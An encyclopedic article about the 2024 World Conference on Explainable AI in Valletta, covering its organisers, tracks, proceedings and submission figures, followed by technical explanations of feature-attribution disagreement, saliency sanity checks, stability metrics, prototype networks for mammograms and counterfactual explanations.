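# The Second World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Valletta, July 2024)

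## The conference, its programme and its size

The second World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI 2024) met at the Mediterranean Conference Centre in Valletta, Malta, from 17 to 19 July 2024. It is part of an annual series that began in Lisbon in 2023 and is unrelated to the company xAI. The conference covers explainable AI (XAI), which is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The organisers accepted 95 full papers, which Springer published in four volumes, and 58 shorter contributions, which appeared in a companion volume.

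### What explainable AI is

Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A bank, for example, might train a model on its past loans and use it to score new applicants. When an applicant is refused, the staff can see the application and the result. They can even print every number inside the model, but there may be millions of them, and reading them will not help anyone understand the refusal. Researchers call this a black-box model because a person cannot follow its route from input to output by inspecting it.

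One response, called post-hoc explanation, is to leave the model unchanged and compute an explanation after training. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 70% chance of repaying and one particular applicant 30%. An attribution method might divide the 40-point drop into minus 25 for existing debts, minus 20 for a short employment record and plus 5 for income. Only some methods produce scores that add up in this way. For an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

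The other response is to build an interpretable-by-design model, whose own reasoning steps can serve as the explanation. This could be a short set of rules that a loan officer can work through by hand, or an image network that compares a new picture with typical examples it has learned. According to the conference's call for papers, EasyChair's *xAI-2024*, the field started with post-hoc methods and is moving towards self-interpretable models, in particular through neuro-symbolic methods. These combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic.

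Part of the reason for that move is that a post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation about the model's calculation, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. A heat map that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray will look sensible to a radiologist. But if the model relied on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images, the heat map is unfaithful, and the radiologist can't tell by looking at it.

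### Organisers, partners and the call for papers

Luca Longo of Technological University Dublin edited the Lisbon proceedings alone, the Valletta proceedings with Sebastian Lapuschkin and Christin Seifert, and the Istanbul proceedings of 2025 with Riccardo Guidotti and Ute Schmid. Longo is also a general chair of the 2026 conference, according to Nakanishi, a professor at Tokyo University of Technology who circulated its call to Japanese database researchers.

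The University of Malta was the conference's official partner in Malta, and in return its academics and researchers paid a reduced registration fee. The sponsors included EurAI (the European Association for Artificial Intelligence) and the Italian technology company Exprivia. Both the university and the company, in Exprivia's *The 2nd World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), linked the event to the EU's AI Act and attributed the interest in explanation to the complexity of models that learn from data and to legal requirements.

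The organisers invited psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists and people from industry. They grouped the topics in the call under seven headings: technical methods, ethics, psychology, social questions, law and administration, safety and security, and applications. The lists under these headings are long and rather uneven. The technical list runs from argumentation theory to neural network pruning. The ethics list includes "dark patterns", meaning explanations that mislead the user, and the psychology list includes the question of whether probabilities have any place in an explanation. Applications ranged from medical diagnosis to drones and agriculture. The same seven headings reappear in ATB's *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from an agricultural research institute in Potsdam about the 2026 conference,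 scheduled for 1 to 3 July in Fortaleza, Brazil.

The published papers cover a narrower range of disciplines than the conference invited. None of the eleven topical sections in the Valletta proceedings has law, philosophy or psychology as its main subject. Legal and ethical questions share one section with privacy, security and trust, and most of the titles in that section are about algorithms. Some of these disciplines appear in the companion volume, which includes a short paper on which branches of law need inherently interpretable models.

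### From submission to publication

Rashid (2024) posted the timetable for the main track and the special tracks to a machine-learning mailing list on 10 March, under the title *The 2nd World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers had already pushed the deadlines back once, giving authors until 15 March to upload their articles, ten days more than originally planned. Decisions were due on 5 April, which left reviewers three weeks. Authors whose papers were accepted had until 15 April to pay the registration fee and send in the final text.

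Full articles could have 12 to 24 pages, including references, and short ones 8 to 12. Springer describes all 95 papers in the proceedings as full papers. The page numbers in *xAI 2024*, an entry in dblp, the standard online bibliography of computer science, fit that description. Papers in the first volume range from 12 to 25 pages and average about 20.

In March the organisers still planned to publish the proceedings in September or October. However, the electronic edition of the fourth volume came out on 9 July and the paperback on 10 July, a week before the conference opened, according to the publisher's page for Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert (2024), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. After the Lisbon conference of July 2023, readers had waited twelve weeks for the electronic edition of its last volume. People who came to Valletta could read a paper before they heard the talk, but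 authors could not revise the published version in light of the discussion there.

### Special tracks, panels and the doctoral consortium

Much of the programme came from special tracks, themed parts of the conference with their own chairs and calls for papers. *Call for XAI-Papers!* from BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin, describes two tracks with chairs from the institute.

Grégoire Montavon and Lorenz Linhardt chaired the track on actionable explainable AI. The track started from the premise that researchers had become fairly good at producing explanations and now had to show what people could do with them. The chairs asked which explanations help experts to decide faster and more accurately, and how people's feedback on an explanation could be used to make the model more robust or bring it into line with human norms. They also wanted work on digital twins, simulated copies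 of real systems, where an interpretable model could guide interventions in the real system. At the following year's conference in Istanbul, a paper by Simon Letzgus, Klaus-Robert Müller and Montavon won the best paper award, according to BIFOLD's *XAI 2025*. The paper deals with explaining models that predict quantities such as prices, and with the need to specify exactly what one wants explained.

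The track on concept-based global explainability had a larger team: Marina Höhne and Kirill Bykov from BIFOLD, and Lapuschkin, Maximilian Dreyer and Johanna Vielhaben from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. A global explanation covers what a network has learned in general, while a local one, such as an attribution for one loan refusal, concerns a single decision. A global method might establish, for example, that an image classifier has learned the concept "striped" and relies on it for zebras. The chairs also invited studies of what individual neurons do, and of circuits, which are smaller networks inside the model that carry a particular piece of information. They used the term "glocal" for work that uses such general findings to explain single decisions.

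On 9 January 2024, Yazan Mualla of the Belfort-Montbéliard University of Technology in France announced a track on human-computer interaction. Mualla (2024) wrote in *Our Special Track on Explainable AI for Improved Human-Computer Interaction* that the conference had just accepted the proposal, so the track's chairs had about two months to find authors. They could offer authors the chance to publish an extended version of their paper in a special issue of the journal *Electronics*. Verena Klös chaired the track on software engineering and XAI. She was also the conference's chair for inclusion and accessibility, according to TU Dresden's *2nd World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

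The programme also had several panel discussions. In one, Maltese professionals discussed what XAI can do for regulation and how it fits with the AI Act. Ganado Advocates, a Maltese law firm, announced in *Paul Micallef Grimaud to participate at XAI-2024* that the panellists would include Micallef Grimaud, a partner at the firm who works on intellectual property and AI.

On the second and third days the organisers made room for less finished work, which Longo, Liu and Montavon describe in the *Preface* to the companion volume. Researchers presented 33 late-breaking papers on work in progress as posters. Seven teams each demonstrated a working system at their own stand, either a research prototype or a commercial product. Eighteen doctoral students had their research proposals accepted for a doctoral consortium of three 90-minute sessions. They presented their projects briefly in the first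 session, then heard lectures on research design and did exercises in the other two. The consortium's committee and mentors numbered 21.

The same people often did several of these jobs. Linhardt, Vielhaben, Mualla and Klös all sat on the committee that reviewed the late-breaking papers and demos. Montavon was a track chair, an editor of the companion volume and a mentor in the doctoral consortium. All three of these tracks used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In a field with this much overlap between organisers, reviewers and authors, that is a weaker check than double-blind review.

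### The proceedings

The four Springer volumes are numbers 2153 to 2156 of the series Communications in Computer and Information Science (CCIS). The editors arranged the 95 papers in eleven topical sections.

| Volume | Topical sections | Papers | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (CCIS 2153) | Interpretable-by-design models and concept-based explanation (10 papers); generative XAI and verifiability (4); metrics, evaluation and benchmarks (10) | 24 | 494 |
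| Part II (CCIS 2154) | Graphs and computer vision; logic, reasoning and rules; model-agnostic and statistical methods | 25 | 514 |
| Part III (CCIS 2155) | Counterfactual explanations and causality (8); fairness, trust, privacy, security, accountability and actionability (14) | 22 | 456 |
| Part IV (CCIS 2156) | Healthcare and computational neuroscience; human-computer interaction and software engineering; applications | 24 | 466 |

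Part II includes "model-agnostic" methods, which are post-hoc methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work with any model. Part III includes counterfactual explanations, which show a changed version of an input that would have changed the model's output, such as the same loan application with a smaller debt.

These headings still reflect the special tracks, but the editors merged most of the tracks with other subjects. Concept-based explanation shares a section with interpretable-by-design models, human-computer interaction shares one with software engineering, and "actionability" is the last of six subjects listed together. Readers therefore can't infer how many papers came through a given track from the number in a section.

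Ten papers in Part I, more than a tenth of the conference's 95, are about how to measure whether an explanation is good. That is a large share for a question that many fields would already have settled. Part I's section on generative AI has four papers, fewer than one would have expected more than a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. The section doesn't include every paper on the subject, as dblp also lists one in Part III on how banking and finance lawyers could use generative AI, and there may be others. Still, the table of contents suggests that generative models were not at the centre of the meeting.

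Language models are somewhat easier to find in the companion volume, number 3793 of the open-access series CEUR Workshop Proceedings, which contains 33 late-breaking papers, seven demos and 18 doctoral proposals of eight pages each. Two of the seven demos listed at dblp concern language models. XAgent uses one to hold a conversation about explanations, and the Inseq toolkit computes attributions for text that a model has generated. One late-breaking paper uses ChatGPT to write explanations for the classification of time series (measurements over time). The samples are small, but a fast-moving subject might plausibly appear first in posters and prototypes.

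### Did the conference grow?

The submission figures don't support the University of Malta's claim, in its announcement of the second edition in Valletta, that the conference was "increasingly popular". The figures below come from the publisher's descriptions of the proceedings for Lisbon (Longo, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*), Valletta (Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert) and Istanbul (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). The acceptance rate is the number of papers divided by the number of submissions.

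| Edition | Submissions | Papers | Acceptance rate | Springer volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, 26–28 July 2023 | 220 | 94 | 43% | 3 |
| Valletta, 17–19 July 2024 | 204 | 95 | 47% | 4 |
| Istanbul, 9–11 July 2025 | 224 | 96 | 43% | 5 |

Submissions fell by 16, or 7%, between Lisbon and Valletta, then recovered in Istanbul to four more than Lisbon had received two years earlier. The fall in 2024 may have been slightly larger, because the Lisbon figure counts "qualified" submissions and the Valletta figure has no such qualifier. If "qualified" means that the organisers removed unsuitable papers before counting, Lisbon received more than 220 submissions.

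The number of papers rose by exactly one each year. The organisers would have published 87 papers in Valletta instead of 95 if they had accepted the same share of submissions as in Lisbon. My guess is that three days of talks have room for about 95 papers and the organisers fill the available slots, but three editions are too few to be sure. If that guess is right, the acceptance rate was higher in 2024 because there were fewer submissions, not because the organisers decided to lower their standards.

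The growing number of volumes is also misleading. The Valletta set has 1,930 pages, including 494 in the first volume, catalogued under Longo (2024), and 456 in the third, according to the library record for Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert (2024), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In the Lisbon set, Part I has 692 pages, according to the bookseller's listing for Longo (2023), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and Part III has 540. Part II would need 698 pages, about as many as Part I, for the Lisbon set to match Valletta's total. Papers average about 21 pages in Part III of the Lisbon set and about 20 in the Valletta set. Springer seems to have divided much the same amount of text among more, thinner books. The proceedings were divided further in 2025, when 96 papers filled five volumes and the editors increased the number of section headings from eleven to twenty, leaving an average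 of fewer than five papers per section. More usefully, the proceedings also became open access that year.

Paderborn University's *New paper at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Valletta conference had participants from over 40 countries and more than 100 speakers. Without a headcount for either 2023 or 2024, growth in attendance cannot be confirmed.

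## Testing whether explanations are right

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its answers with labels people have given to the same photographs. They cannot test explanations of a black-box model this way, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

Two common ways to test an explanation are to build artificial data in which the researcher knows how much each feature contributes, and to check a property that a correct explanation should have, such as changing when the model changes. Two of the papers on metrics that dblp lists in Part I of the proceedings are general benchmarks, one by Perotti and colleagues and one, BEExAI, by Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry. Among the more specialised papers, Llorente and colleagues evaluate explanations for networks that process graphs, and Huang and colleagues measure whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

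### Three methods and one multiplication

Even a model that is easy to understand may have several explanations. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ gives 6 for the input (2, 3), but there may be more than one way to say how much each number contributed to that output.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Here it is $(x_2, x_1)$, or (3, 2), so the first input seems to matter more. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each score by the value of its input and gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12, twice the output.

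The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To use it here we need a baseline, a set of values that stand in for features we treat as absent. Let the baseline be (0, 0), and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their real values and all others have their baseline values. For a model with $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

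$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With two features, there are two orders. If $x_1$ joins first, the output goes from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(2,0) = 0$, a change of 0. If $x_1$ joins second, the output goes from $f(0,3) = 0$ to $f(2,3) = 6$, a change of 6. The average is 3, and the same steps give 3 for $x_2$. Of the three pairs of scores, only (3, 3) adds up to the output, 6.

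The other two can still be right. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. The Shapley value also depends on the baseline. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (2, 3), which adds up to the difference between 6 and $f(1,1) = 1$. The second number now matters more, although the gradient ranked the first one higher. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because each method rests on its own mathematical assumptions.

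### Why attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues called disagreement between explanations of the same prediction the "disagreement problem". According to Sarpong and Commey, they compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between such explanations. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

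Koenen and Wright (2024) argued in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that feature attribution methods for neural networks disagree mostly because they measure different things. They reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, a widely used dataset about criminal defendants in the US, and then sorted the methods into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the scores measure |
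|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | How strongly the output reacts to a small change in a feature |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Each feature's share of the output, usually against an implicit baseline of zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Each feature's share of the difference from a baseline that the user chooses |
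| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Each feature's share of the difference from the average prediction |

Koenen and Wright used a small simulation to show how much the baseline matters. They trained a network on 2,000 cases generated by the formula $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ averages 2. $X_2$ contributes about 2 to a typical prediction when the baseline is zero, but about nothing when the baseline is the average case. A bar chart for the same case could therefore show $X_2$ as important or irrelevant, depending on the baseline.

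For the main simulations, Koenen and Wright added up the effects of 12 features. Some effects were linear, some were piecewise linear or had jumps, and some features were categories instead of numbers. Because they had written the formula, they knew what each feature contributed in each case. They computed attributions for 1,000 test cases and correlated them with the true contributions, separately for each feature. They repeated every setting 200 times.

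The Shapley-based methods did well throughout, as did Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT when the baseline was the average case. Gradient times input coped with linear effects but got much worse on non-linear ones. Plain gradients failed, sometimes with negative correlations. This was expected, because the gradient of a linear effect is the same for every case and so can't show which cases have large contributions and which have small ones. Most of the other methods agreed once the data were shifted so that every feature averaged zero, which makes the zero and average baselines the same.

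Plain gradients did much better in another experiment. Only 10 of its 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked which features each method ranked in its top ten. For linear effects, plain gradients separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline separated them less well. A feature can matter a great deal to a model and still contribute nothing to the prediction for a person whose value is average.

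Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, and that their results contradict the disagreement problem. The second claim is too strong. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so if one method gives every applicant's debts 20 points more than another does, the two correlate perfectly. But a refused applicant gets a single explanation, and 20 points may decide whether debts or income ranks higher. The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge. In the multiplication example, which consists entirely of an interaction, gradient times input and the Shapley value gave (6, 6) and (3, 3) even though both used a zero baseline.

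Later work still treats the baseline as a cause of disagreement and adds the causes missing from the simulations. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement either to the way a method fills in absent features or to its treatment of interactions, and searches for regions of the data in which explanations agree. It also gives an example in which methods disagree about a feature with a purely linear effect because the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey explain why this happens. A method can replace an absent feature without regard to the others, or with values that are plausible given the features present, and the two choices are certain to agree only when the features are independent.

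Nobody has found a baseline that suits every case, according to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025). The choice of baseline also affects tests of attribution methods. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-scoring features first and measure how quickly the output falls. To remove a pixel, they have to replace it with something, such as black or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the replacement. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built models so that the right attributions are known, but they are right only relative to a baseline.

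*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), on detecting floods in satellite radar images, points out that methods that agree can all be wrong. Anyone auditing a decision may have more trouble with a different kind of disagreement, in which models make the same predictions but rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. A better choice of baseline wouldn't remove these differences, because the models work differently.

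### Randomising the network

If we replace everything a network has learned with random numbers, a faithful explanation of its output should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the model parameter randomisation test:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values and compute the map again.
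3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down and repeat until no trained layer is left.

In their experiments, the gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. This version of the gradient produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, but its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model.

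Several researchers objected to the way the test measures change. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) re-examined the original findings for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero whether the network is trained or random, and this alone pushes the rank correlation towards 1. Adebayo and colleagues had also dropped the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation fell to zero.

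The choice of images also affects the test result. In a picture of a single digit, a saliency map may highlight the digit even for a random network, because there is nothing else to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test.

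Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test starts at the output, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above cannot make it relevant, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, also favours noisy methods, because it compares images patch by patch, and two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. In tests that covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

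Some of these critics had a stake in the outcome. Sundararajan and Taly helped invent Integrated Gradients, and Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP. But their main points are easy to check, and Yona and Greenfeld reached a similar conclusion about guided backpropagation using a different method.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented two repairs in Valletta in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), having first published them in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version of the test adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Averaging removes much of the noise that had counted in favour of gradient methods. This version also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain.

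The efficient version compares only the original network with a completely random one and doesn't measure similarity at all. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins and calculates their entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread out. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map from the random network, the result is

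$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues expect $q$ to be positive for a faithful method, because a random network has nothing orderly to explain. This removes the advantage for noisy methods, but the bins record only how many pixels have each score, not where those pixels are. $q$ could therefore be zero even if the highlighted area moved from a dog's head to an empty corner.

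Hedström and colleagues tried ten attribution methods on two networks for ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing. Smoothing made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so noise explained only a small part of the gap. Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods. No method came first on every task. As a control, they also tested random scores unrelated to the network. These ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them.

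To check whether the repaired tests were more reliable, the researchers disturbed the images and networks slightly, which should not change a test's results, and then severely, which should. Each test received a score between 0 and 1 in each of 16 settings. The new efficient version scored highest in nine settings and the new smooth version in the other seven. The new versions look less impressive when the published scores are averaged.

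| Images | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing (8 settings) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet photographs (8 settings) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

On small, simple images, the efficient version clearly improves on the test it was meant to fix. On photographs it is no more reliable than that test, although it takes less computation because it needs only two maps. Hedström and colleagues advise against judging an explanation method by any single metric.

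Their versions have not replaced the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists parameter randomisation as a measure of fidelity and cites both the Valletta paper and Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still randomises from the output downwards, but treats the result as a supplementary check because of the test's known shortcomings. It found that SplitLRP produced almost identical maps after the last three layers had been randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that this is weak evidence against SplitLRP, since all the layers below were intact. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) avoids the fixed order by randomising ten layers chosen at random. But it scores each method by how weakly the old and new maps correlate, so noisy methods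 still have an advantage.

### Testing the measures of stability

Researchers also often check stability, which means that a tiny change to an input should not produce a very different explanation. Two common measures, MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity, add small random changes to an input and record the largest and the average change in the explanation. Lower scores are better, and 0 means the explanation never changed.

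In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested two stability measures on cases where they thought the right result was obvious. The first was a decision tree, a model whose rules can be read directly, trained on 50,000 artificial images. Both measures gave 0, as expected. The second used random noise in place of both the predictions and the explanations. The researchers expected a score of 1, for complete instability, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, indicating almost perfect stability.

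They blame the restriction to a small neighbourhood around each input, but that can't fully explain the low scores. Under the published formula, two independent noise maps of the kind they used would differ by far more than 1 on any normal-sized image, however close together the inputs were. The scores probably depend on how the software sampled or scaled the maps. Anyone using these measures should therefore run the noise check on their own code first, but the result doesn't prove that the definitions are unsound.

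Both measures remain in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes them and recommends the maximum for high-stakes decisions because an average can hide a single large jump. *DocXEval* (2026) applies them to models that read documents, disturbing each type of input separately.

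## Prototype models and counterfactual explanations

Prototype networks compare an image with typical examples, and counterfactual explanations show what would have changed the output. Neither approach scores input features.

### How a prototype network reaches a decision

Most prototype networks for images build on ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019. It starts with an ordinary neural network that divides the image into a coarse grid and turns each cell into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet compares every prototype with every cell, using a similarity formula that Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give as

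$$s = \log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the vector for the cell, $p$ is the prototype and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.7 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.1 at a squared distance of 9. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the image.

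The last step is a weighted sum of the similarities. Every prototype belongs to a class, and training starts with a weight of 1 for that class and −0.5 for the others. Suppose a network for mammograms has one malignant and one benign prototype, and a new image has a similarity of 3 to the malignant one and 1 to the benign one. With these starting weights, the malignant class scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the benign class scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network predicts cancer.

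During training, the program first moves the vectors for image parts towards the prototypes of their own class and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of that class, so researchers can show users part of a real image. Finally, it adjusts the weights on the similarities. Anyone can check the final sum, but the similarities come from a neural network that nobody can follow in detail. The explanation is therefore useful only if the prototypes mean something to its readers.

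### Prototypes in mammograms

Earlier studies of prototype networks for breast cancer had mostly supported their explanations with a few good examples. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, measured the quality of the prototypes systematically. They compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net. BRAIxProtoPNet++ adds a second network that processes the whole image and passes what it has learned to the prototype network. It also takes every prototype from a different training image. PIP-Net trains the neural network's own channels to act as prototypes, rather than using separate prototype vectors, and removes most of the channels' connections to the classes.

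The study also included three black-box models: EfficientNet, ConvNext and GMIC, which was designed for mammograms. The researchers trained each model three times on each of three public datasets. CBIS-DDSM has 3,103 mammograms and CMMD, from China, has 5,202, all labelled benign or malignant. VinDr-Mammo has 20,000 images from two Vietnamese hospitals, graded on a five-point scale of suspicion.

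The table shows the average AUC as a percentage. For two classes, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | CBIS-DDSM | VinDr-Mammo | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 76 | 77 | 83 |
| ConvNext | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| GMIC | 80 | 80 | 83 |
| ProtoPNet | 77 | 79 | 83 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 79 | 81 | 86 |
| PIP-Net | 75 | 78 | 81 |

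ConvNext is the fairest comparison because all three prototype networks were built on top of it. PIP-Net scored three to five points lower than ConvNext, and ProtoPNet scored one to four points lower. BRAIxProtoPNet++ scored one or two points lower on two datasets and two points higher on CMMD. Using prototypes therefore sacrificed little accuracy.

To judge the prototypes, Pathak and colleagues needed to know what each part of an image showed. Only CBIS-DDSM has annotations this detailed, which mark masses (lumps) and calcifications (calcium deposits) and describe their shape, edges or distribution, giving 132 categories. For each prototype, the researchers took the ten training patches that matched it best and applied seven criteria.

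| Criterion | Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Prototypes that can affect a decision | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevance | Share of prototypes with an abnormality in at least one of their ten patches | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Specialisation | Share of a relevant prototype's ten patches that show its main type, mass or calcification | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
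| Uniqueness | Different categories per relevant prototype | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage | Share of the 132 categories that have a prototype | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Class-specificity | Share of relevant prototypes with the highest weight for the right class | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Localisation | Overlap of the ten strongest patches with the abnormality | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

These are poor results. About two thirds of the prototypes never matched an abnormality, even though a match required only one of ten patches to show one. Many prototypes showed normal tissue, black background or the edge of the breast, and several of ProtoPNet's showed the chest muscle. The specialisation scores, 0.22 to 0.37, are also low. There are only two types of abnormality, so the score would be at least 0.5 if all ten patches showed an abnormality. Many of the patches behind even a "relevant" prototype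 therefore show no annotated abnormality.

Pathak and colleagues are more positive about class-specificity and say that most relevant prototypes are associated with the correct class. But ProtoPNet scored 0.52, and random guessing between two classes would score about 0.5. They also report that prototype networks locate abnormalities better than GMIC, which scored 0.05. That comparison allowed the prototype networks ten patches and GMIC six. With only their strongest patch, the prototype networks scored between 0.04 and 0.07.

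PIP-Net seems the easiest to read. An average of 27 prototypes contributed to its decision on a single image, whereas nearly all of ProtoPNet's 400 did, far too many for a radiologist to check. However, PIP-Net's number of usable prototypes varied widely across the three training runs, averaging 90 with a standard deviation of 83. Its high uniqueness also results partly from having few prototypes. In one run, its 16 relevant prototypes covered ten categories, while the 135 in a run of BRAIxProtoPNet++ covered 33. Three of the researchers, including Christin Seifert, an editor of the Valletta proceedings, had helped invent PIP-Net, but they reported its weaknesses as well as those of the other models. They did not ask radiologists to assess the prototypes, leaving that for future work.

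Schlötterer and Seifert returned to the subject with Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers. The number and quality of prototypes were still the main problem. Users also can't tell whether the network matched two patches by colour, shape or texture. One newer design, LucidPPN, separates out only colour. The number of papers in the survey peaked in 2023 and then fell. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the open problems may have held the field back, though their search may have missed some papers. Schlinge and colleagues released software with 22 measures of prototype quality, 13 of them new. They don't yet consider these networks reliable enough to support decisions, because people struggle to predict the output correctly from the explanation.

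### Counterfactuals for a refused loan

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused loan applicant what would have led to approval, which even a good prototype wouldn't do. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt is at least 10, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 15 − 6 = 9, so the bank refuses. The score would reach 10 with an income of 32 (16 − 6) or with debts of about 16.7 (15 − 5), and each of these changed applications is a counterfactual.

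A counterfactual is usually defined as the closest input that gets the desired result. Raising income takes a change of 2 and cutting debt takes a change of 3.3, so the first counterfactual is closer. Changing both, to an income of 31.47 and debts of 19.12, also gives 10 and is closer still, at a straight-line distance of 1.7. But it is less sparse (it changes more features), and many people would find "earn 2,000 more" easier to understand than two odd amounts. The ranking also depends on treating 1,000 euros of income and 1,000 euros of debt as equally large changes.

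A counterfactual should also be plausible. An applicant with an income of 18 would score only 9 even with no debts. If the program may change only debt, it will suggest debts of −3.3, which makes no sense.

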